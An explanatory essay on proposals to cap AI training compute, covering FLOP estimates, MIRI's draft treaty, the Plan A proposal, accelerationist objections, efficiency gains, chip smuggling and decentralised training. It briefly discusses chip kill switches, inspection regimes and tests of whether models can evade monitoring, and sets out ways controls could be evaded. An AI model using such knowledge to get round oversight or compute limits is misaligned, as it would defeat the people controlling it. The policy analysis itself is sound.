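# The accelerationist and open-source case against limits on AI computing power, and the replies to it

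## What a compute cap is, and who opposes it

A compute cap is a legal ceiling on the computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence model. Its supporters, mostly people who fear that developers will lose control of very capable AI, want governments to enforce it through the specialised chips used for training. Its opponents include "effective accelerationists", an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, programmers who give their models away, and researchers who don't oppose regulation in general. Caps remain proposals. Governments have so far used training compute to decide which developers must report on or test their models, and much of the writing against compute limits is about these milder rules.

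### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

Developers can work out the total in two ways. The first starts from the model. In a typical language model, each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about six operations for every token, or word fragment, of training text: two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameter afterwards. That gives a rule of thumb:

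C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The second way starts from the hardware, and multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the seconds they run.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and an inspector can check the figure against the hardware later. The law article lists both as attractions for regulators. It adds that nobody can train a model without compute, that performance rises fairly steadily with compute, and that frontier training costs so many millions of dollars that a high enough threshold would not affect universities and small firms. The chips are also scarce and, unlike data and algorithms, depend on a few companies. NVIDIA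 designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies on this bottleneck in the *Summary* (2026) of its treaty proposal. MIRI is a nonprofit which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

Training compute is counted in different ways. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act counts all of these, including the compute used to generate artificial training data. Compute is also a loose guide to what a model can do, and the law article recommends it only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". This supports thresholds more strongly than caps, because a threshold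 that catches a harmless model means some paperwork for the developer, whereas a cap would keep everyone from having the model.

### Thresholds, caps and hardware controls

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with duties such as evaluation and incident reporting. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold, the same year, but the governor vetoed it. A compute cap makes it illegal to train above a set amount of compute, which none of these measures did.

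Hardware controls are rules or built-in features that track AI chips, restrict who may hold them, or allow someone to shut them off. They could enforce a threshold or a cap, but they can also exist without either. Scott Alexander notes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that in January 2026 the Trump administration began to require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and certify their customers' physical security. The rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China and did not limit training.

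### Two proposals for a cap

MIRI's draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China with three limits on training. Training above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would ban post-training, meaning further work on an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP, and all training above 10^24 FLOP.

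That last figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the revoked American one. It is also less than the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using these models, but no one could train another with that much compute. The limit is low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and the authors think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

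The draft also requires owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Running at 40% of that speed, sixteen would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would take about five years to reach the cap of 10^24. The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the reporting rule within weeks, but could hardly break the cap alone.

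That arithmetic could fail if many small clusters trained one model together, or if better methods got more from each operation. The draft therefore restricts research into decentralised training and into methods that sharply cut the compute a model needs. Enforcement ranges from sanctions to, as a last resort, cyber or military strikes on sites that are building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and opening some routes to authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not exist.

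Plan A is looser in some respects and more elaborate in others. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose six authors for this plan include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it on 9 July 2026. The plan takes the form of a year-by-year story in which the United States and China strike a deal and delay superintelligence to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. Alexander, who wrote a little of the text but is not a listed author, sets out its rules for chips:

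- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and submit to inspection.
- Buyers do the same, and need permission to resell.
- Data centres that house the chips do the same, and must be very secure against cyber-attack.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either country halt them at any time. Until that is ready, cruder kill switches would serve.
- Data centres that train AI post basic facts about their work, such as the size of training runs, to a public database, and must be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run.

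After 2030, the two countries would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but they would not try to find and remove existing ones. Phones and laptops fall outside the chip rules, although the plan would consider tradable quotas or redesigned consumer chips if production approached twice its present level.

Plan A has no fixed FLOP limit comparable to MIRI's 10^24. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest that quotes the plan at length, describes a temporary worldwide halt to new training runs. From the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, both countries would raise a common ceiling at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI is about as able as the best human minds. Plan A gives two reasons for raising the ceiling: any treaty will probably weaken within a few decades,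 and a fixed ceiling would give a hidden project more time to catch up. Alexander describes the ceiling as a limit on capabilities in one essay and on compute in the other, so an objection to FLOP counts may not apply to Plan A.

The two proposals treat openness in nearly opposite ways. MIRI's draft would restrict the sharing of certain research, while Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models and withhold only the weights. The plan's reasons for withholding weights are that a covert project could use them if they were released and that anyone can strip out their safeguards. Alexander is less confident about this than the authors, because a government might adopt the ban on open weights without the duty to publish.

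### Effective accelerationism

An anonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. *Forbes* later identified the account's owner as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google and now runs Extropic, a company that aims to build a new kind of AI hardware. Verdon says on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) that he wrote the movement's manifesto with Bayeslord, another pseudonymous account.

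*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a set of points on the Beff Jezos newsletter, starts the accelerationist argument with the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and release it as heat. Arrangements that do this better are exponentially more probable. In this account, life is one such arrangement, and intelligence helps living things find more energy. Companies and states are larger organisms of the same sort that compete for resources, and the market steers resources to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. On this view, capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.

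The case against regulation then rests on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. As stated in the notes, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. By this argument, a regulator who narrows what people may try slows the whole system's improvement. Regulators also work from crude models and partial information, and their mistakes affect everyone below them. The conclusion in the notes is that the best course is to let the free market find uses for new technologies such as AI. Verdon also told Fridman that there is "so much upside to lose" by stopping good futures in advance.

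A physical theory of which arrangements of matter are likely does not show which are good, so it supports the notes' argument less than they assume. The notes move from likely to good with a phrase about following "the will of the universe". They also say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. A future in which machines had replaced people could then count as growth, though a cap is supposed to prevent that outcome.

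The economic half of the argument does not depend on the physics, and it is the half that safety advocates try to answer. Scher and colleagues agree that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. But they reply that trial and error works only where people survive the errors, and that a failure with superintelligence might leave no one able to correct it. Verdon does not accept the premise. He asks those who predict doom to lay out the chain of events and put a probability on each link, and says he very often finds a link that is highly unlikely. Multiplying the probabilities is sound for any one chain, and five steps at 50% each come to about 3%. But the total risk is the sum over every chain that ends badly, including those nobody has thought of, so an unlikely link in one chain makes only that chain unlikely.

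The two sides are closer on the harm of delay than they sound. Alexander says preventing technological progress has historically been "one of the worst possible bets". He defends Plan A because he expects AI to become so powerful soon that even the slow path would bring double-digit and then triple-digit annual growth in the 2030s, more than most accelerationists expect from the fast path. He also says that if AI brings only modest gains by the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to me to be about how strong AI will become, and how soon.

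The notes and Verdon's remarks to Fridman oppose top-down control of technology in general and do not single out a compute cap. The founders do not oppose all safety work. The New Atlantis quotes Bayeslord calling reliability engineering "valuable work" and objecting only to being guided by fear.

### Opponents outside the movement

The New Atlantis lists Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among the technology figures drawn to e/acc. His firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, according to Mother Jones, so it has money at stake in any limit on them. That is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't refute them. The firm's public case is more practical than Verdon's. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) complain that executive orders chilled innovation and that officials wrongly likened open-source AI to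 nuclear weapons. They want regulators to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. They also describe open source as both a business strategy and an ideology. The executive orders they criticize imposed duties on developers but set no ceiling on training.

Other critics share some of these conclusions but are not accelerationists. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in 2023 against licences for AI models, mainly because he was concerned about who would end up holding the power. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether compute thresholds track risk at all. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, also doubts that training compute is the right thing to regulate.

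Between them the opponents make two claims, and a reader can accept either one alone:

1. *A cap cannot work.* Developers would find other routes to the same capability, or would break the limit without being caught.
2. *A cap should not be tried.* Even a cap that worked would cost more in liberty, dispersed power and lost progress than it saved in risk.

The first claim is about engineering and policing, so evidence can in principle settle it. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes a more sweeping version from the e/acc manifesto, which says that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". But the movement also warns in its own notes that over-regulation slows progress, which concedes that rules can have an effect. The second claim depends partly on values and partly on how dangerous one thinks AI is. The two claims are also in tension. A cap that barely restrains developers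 can't forfeit much growth, and the more closely governments monitor chips to enforce a cap, the stronger the objection on grounds of liberty becomes. To hold both claims, opponents must also argue that any enforcement strict enough to succeed would be too intrusive to accept.

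## Why they say a cap on computation would not limit capability

The argument that a cap would fail starts from the difference between an operation and what a developer gets out of it. It has three steps:

1. A cap fixes the number of operations in a training run.
2. Researchers keep finding methods that get more capability from each operation. This is called algorithmic efficiency.
3. The best model that anyone may legally train therefore keeps improving, although the cap has not moved.

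Effective compute equals A × C, where C is the number of operations in a run and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to a starting year. A cap limits C but not A, so if A doubles, a run at the cap achieves what used to take a run twice as large. The dispute is about how fast A rises, whether it would keep rising under a cap, and whether a regulator could lower the cap to match.

The best-known versions of the argument are criticisms of compute thresholds. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expected the thresholds then in force to fail. She also thought that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any particular number but a weaker reason to reject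 a cap, because Scher and colleagues start from the same uncertainty and conclude that the number should be very low.

The same year, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that a fixed threshold catches more and more small developers as compute gets cheaper. But if the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses small models that have become capable. Ball's example was GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion parameters when it was released in March 2023. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

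The second half of the dilemma is more serious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. At those rates, after five years a run of fixed size would cost about a quarter as much, while a fixed capability would need less than a two-hundredth of the operations. A cap also changes the dilemma, because its supporters would want to lower it as methods improve, so it would reach smaller and smaller developers.

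In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) reply directly to Hooker. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they know of no better measure that a regulator can take cheaply before a model exists. They would use compute only as a first filter, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also proposes, and evaluations would help decide what developers must do. They add that a threshold may need to come down as efficiency rises, or go up if the models it covers turn out to be harmless.

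This defence doesn't extend to caps, since Heim and Koessler say compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. They also treat efficiency gains as gradual progress, not as a way around the rules. Under a cap, better methods would be one of the few legal ways to get ahead, so developers would have more reason to look for them.

### How fast a cap would have to fall

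Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of efficiency gains. The authors, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute like this:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore shrinks each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

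At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. To keep capability from rising, a regulator would have to halve the cap about every four and a half months. If the cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, in about two and a half years it would allow a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three LLaMA generations gave factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5, but that figure mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. The table shows how much compute would be needed, at three of these rates, to match the capability that 10^26 FLOP gives today.

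| Years from now | 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Even in the slowest column, a fixed cap allows a hundredfold gain in five years. The obvious reply is to lower the cap on a schedule, but the regulator would have to guess the rate, because the slowest and fastest columns differ 14-fold after three years. If the cap fell too slowly, capability would still climb, and if it fell too fast, it would ban models weaker than those it was meant to stop.

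A cap can also fall only so far before it reaches hardware that nobody monitors. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, that cluster could match what takes 10^26 FLOP today in about three and a half years. If it falls 2.5-fold each year, that would take nearly seven years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must monitor more and more compute over time, or monitor a large share of it from the start.

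### Whether the gains reach smaller training runs

The table assumes that a better method helps a small run as much as a large one. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this, and that efficiency might rise faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. If so, developers under a low cap would gain less than the table suggests.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested for the effect experimentally. The researchers changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. At small scale, the improvements they tested gave a combined efficiency gain of less than tenfold. With other researchers' estimates added for methods they had not tested, the total was still below a hundredfold. An earlier estimate, also led by Ho, had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023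 at 22,000-fold.

They then compared two designs at several sizes: the LSTM, an older kind of network, and the Transformer, which replaced it in language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a stricter one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, both of which help more as runs grow. The larger figures are extrapolations, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters.

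The study casts most doubt on the bottom of the table, where runs have shrunk so far that newer methods may help them less. It offers less support for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. That limit is about 77 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain, so developers under it would keep the improvements in the study. They might fail to find the next improvement, because a method that helps only in very large runs can look unimpressive in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress for this reason.

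Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects a smaller effect. He asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself while the supply of chips stayed roughly constant, which is close to conditions under a cap. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The new methods are about three times as efficient as the old ones at the larger scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the smaller scale, so most of the measured gain would survive without the extra compute.

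Davidson asks companies to publish the real figures. His example also involves only a threefold difference in scale. MIRI's cap would cut a developer that now trains with 10^26 FLOP to a hundredth of that, and the loss from so large a cut could be much larger.

### Capability that the training count misses

Some gains in capability come from outside the main training run. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, use extra computation on a question before they answer it. Ball thought that they probably fell outside California's SB 1047 for this reason, and that the bill was therefore outdated before it could become law. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such "reasoning" models gave about the same gain as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The extra computation raises the developer's running costs and requires chips, so a limit on the total number of chips would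 still restrain the developer, but a cap on training would not.

Fine-tuning and similar work after pre-training can also add a lot of capability with little compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that the gains can match those from using 5 to 20 times the training compute, while fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They therefore advised regulators to count pre-training alone. That advice looks dated now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. MIRI's separate limit on post-training is partly a response to this problem.

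Developers can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, which researchers call distillation. Training the small model may take little compute, but its ability comes partly from the compute used to train the large model, its teacher. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their data for this reason. A cap would eventually close this loophole, since new teachers would have to stay under it too. But existing teachers would remain in use, even under MIRI's draft. Unless another rule prevented it, developers could pass part of those teachers' ability on to models trained within the limit.

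### Anthropic's figures

The opponents' best recent evidence comes from an AI company that supports regulation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that outsiders had typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute.

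His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish did not conclude that regulators should stop counting computation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, even though it expects the change to affect its own models more than those of most other developers.

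The news also worried people who favour a treaty. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) pointed out that Plan A would publish new training methods on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's figure is for "most" Claude models, which may not include the strongest ones, and Nesov guesses that those took more than 10^26 FLOP. Either way, 10^26 is a hundred times MIRI's cap, so Kaplan's figure doesn't show that anyone could train these models under that cap.

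Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This supports another reply to the efficiency argument, that researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. The reply works for a limit on the total stock of chips, but it is weaker for a ceiling on each training run, because a company with plenty of chips could run thousands of experiments below the ceiling and let its AI models do much of the research.

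Tadepalli modelled a related possibility, in which AI systems speed up AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a cap and chip limits would create. The result therefore shows at most that a fixed supply of chips might not be enough to stop the acceleration.

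### Limiting measured capability instead

If compute no longer tracks capability, a limit could apply to capability directly. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit of this kind on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Developers usually track its logarithm, called loss. Each company would commit not to cross a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would be a voluntary pledge between companies, unlike a legal cap.

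A limit on loss would cover efficiency gains, because loss falls whether a developer uses more compute or better methods. It could miss gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the stage that loss measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

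Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported the same gap in Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The test conditions varied, so small differences may mean little.

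Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models, including whether they can evade monitoring, with a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators inside the companies would take part.

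These measures would account for efficiency better than a count of operations does, but they are harder for an outsider to check. An inspector needs access to the model itself, not just the chips, to measure loss or capability, and most capability tests can't be run until the model is trained. Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as a first filter for that reason, though they would use them as a second step.

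## Why they say chips and training runs cannot be policed

Any limit on computation depends on a government knowing where the chips are and what they are running. Opponents expect governments to lack that knowledge, because smugglers move chips across borders, developers can split one training run among many sites, and a government that signs a treaty may cheat. The evidence is best on smuggling, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

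### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have evaded those controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The researchers added up the chips that, according to indictments and news reports, had left legal supply chains or gone missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. After allowing for false allegations and undetected smuggling, they got about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. Both methods involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that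 investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. An analyst at ChinaTalk had earlier put the total at 452,000, well within Epoch AI's range.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 of NVIDIA's B300 servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors called a senior NVIDIA manager the "central figure". The American government is also expanding its controls. The Commerce Department has said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will generally need licences, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

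Export controls are an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work, though. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only have to get past foreign governments. Under a joint cap, the Chinese authorities would also be looking for the chips, unless they were hiding the chips themselves.

Verdon wants to make computing even harder to contain by building much denser hardware, so that computing can be everywhere. If he succeeds, a powerful cluster might not need a large building or an unusual supply of electricity, which are two of the signs inspectors look for. But someone would still have to manufacture the new chips, and a government could register that factory like any other.

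Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the general case for controlling AI through hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes the site hard to hide, and only a few firms can design or make the chips. One mechanism they discuss would physically limit how chips connect to one another, so that owners couldn't join enough of them for a very large training run. They disagree among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable. They list evasion as a weakness of the approach, along with the incentive it gives countries to build their own supply chains.

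China already designs and makes its own chips. Alexander's list in Astral Codex Ten of the companies that matter includes the Chinese chip designer Huawei and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. American control over NVIDIA and TSMC therefore isn't enough for a worldwide cap, and China would have to supervise its own factories and admit inspectors.

Factory controls would cover new chips. To find those already sold, Plan A would use customer records and look for the giant data centres that hold most of them. It expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Similarly, Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, or perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

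The 1.5% of chips that would escape can be smaller than the 3% of the world's compute that smugglers have already moved, because a smuggled chip may sit in an ordinary Chinese data centre that inspectors would visit. The world's stock is also growing, so chips smuggled by 2025 will be a smaller share of it by the time of any deal. But NVIDIA's customer records are wrong for smuggled chips, so a Chinese government that meant to cheat would probably start with those.

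### Runs spread over many sites

Ball's argument about scattered training concerned identity checks at data centres, not a cap on compute. California's SB 1047 and a rule proposed by the Commerce Department would have required data centres to check a customer's identity only if the customer used enough compute to train a large model. Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional that a developer could split the run among several centres and stay below the threshold at each one.

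He said nobody knew whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip, and he thought it unlikely that millions of home computers would ever train a leading model together. He still expected progress, because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it. Large companies can't get enough electricity at one site, universities have only small clusters, and Chinese developers are short of chips.

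A regulator could close much of this gap by adding up each developer's use across all sites, which a register of chips would make easier. This would miss runs on unregistered chips, but the main obstacle to those is the speed of the public internet. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging corrections to its parameters, and the internet is far slower than the wiring inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model of 671 billion parameters at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years without special methods. Memory is a second obstacle, since the simplest methods require every participant to hold a full copy of the model.

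Researchers have eased both problems by having participants exchange less data, exchange it less often, or hold only part of the model each, but these methods make training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that splitting a run among eight groups of chips has the same effect as cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5, and that a run split among 10,000 might need six times as many operations as a centralised one. Epoch AI still doubts that network speed will be the limit on decentralised training, and expects the limit to be a shortage of people with enough chips to contribute.

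*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest decentralised training run, by total compute, among those with published figures. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and software scored each participant's contribution to keep out cheats. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. It did about as well on standard tests as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. The largest known training run of any kind, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, so the decentralised run used about 0.1% as much. Alexander gave the same percentage in Astral Codex Ten in July.

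Later runs don't seem to have used more computing power than the Covenant run. *Agora* (2026) reports an open run in May and June that used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the Covenant total. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls a 100-billion-parameter model the largest decentralised run yet, but it was trained on only 48 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Even at full theoretical speed, those chips would need about a year to perform as many operations as the Covenant run.

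Decentralised training runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest centralised ones. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can keep finding the chips. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, was the largest project of its kind. At its peak speed, it would have taken 100 days to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A network as well funded as Bitcoin's could perform far more in that time.

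The 0.1% figure is very reassuring for a cap near 10^26 FLOP, but not for MIRI's cap of 10^24, because the Covenant run used almost half that much compute and 48 times the draft treaty's reporting threshold. However, the run was public and its participants were not small. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports about 20 of them, each with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that a B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so each participant had roughly 20 H100-equivalents, more than the 16 that MIRI would allow outside a monitored facility. A similar run would have to use more and smaller clusters to escape the draft treaty's rules, which would make it less efficient.

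Ordinary phones and laptops are a much weaker threat. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander argues that slow connections and limited memory make each device far less useful than its raw speed suggests, and that no government could enlist so many of them in secret. Better methods will lower the percentage, but even if they became 36 times as efficient, training would still take 0.14–0.28% of the world's devices, which is millions of them.

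Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered machines than other parts of training, because participants can generate a model's practice attempts separately and send back the results. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, has used more than 800 machines this way. As developers do more reinforcement learning, slow networks will be less of an obstacle to evading a cap.

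### Governments that refuse or cheat

The arguments so far assume that the governments with the most chips want the cap to hold. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of Plan A, questions whether China would sign at all. The plan assumes that by 2029 China will be so far behind in AI that it fears being left powerless. The reviewer puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, and is unsure whether it will grow, whether it would bring dominance, or whether Chinese leaders would notice in time if it did. China already leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, and may be too confident to see a need for one of the most invasive agreements in history.

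Other critics say China might accept equality with the United States but would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent, while American leaders would insist on staying ahead. If both claims are right, no deal is possible. Plan A's common ceiling offers China a tie, which Alexander thinks would suit the side that is losing. That makes the plan harder to win support for in Washington. One Plan A author replied to the review that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more.

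The reviewer also complains that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. It describes in detail how each country would watch the other's chips, and how each could destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down, but it includes little about how they would decide what to forbid. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China gives way. The reviewer compares this unfavourably with the World Trade Organization, whose members agree in advance on how to resolve disputes so that the stronger country doesn't simply win.

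The plan's author answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought that even loose bargaining with full information would improve on the present. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which is partly about whether anyone would sign, because leaders would be giving their main rival the power to cripple their economy. The reviewer also argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas in AI the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

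This complaint applies less to a numerical cap, because a training run either exceeds 10^24 FLOP or it doesn't. But if the number has to fall as methods improve, the governments will need to agree on each reduction.

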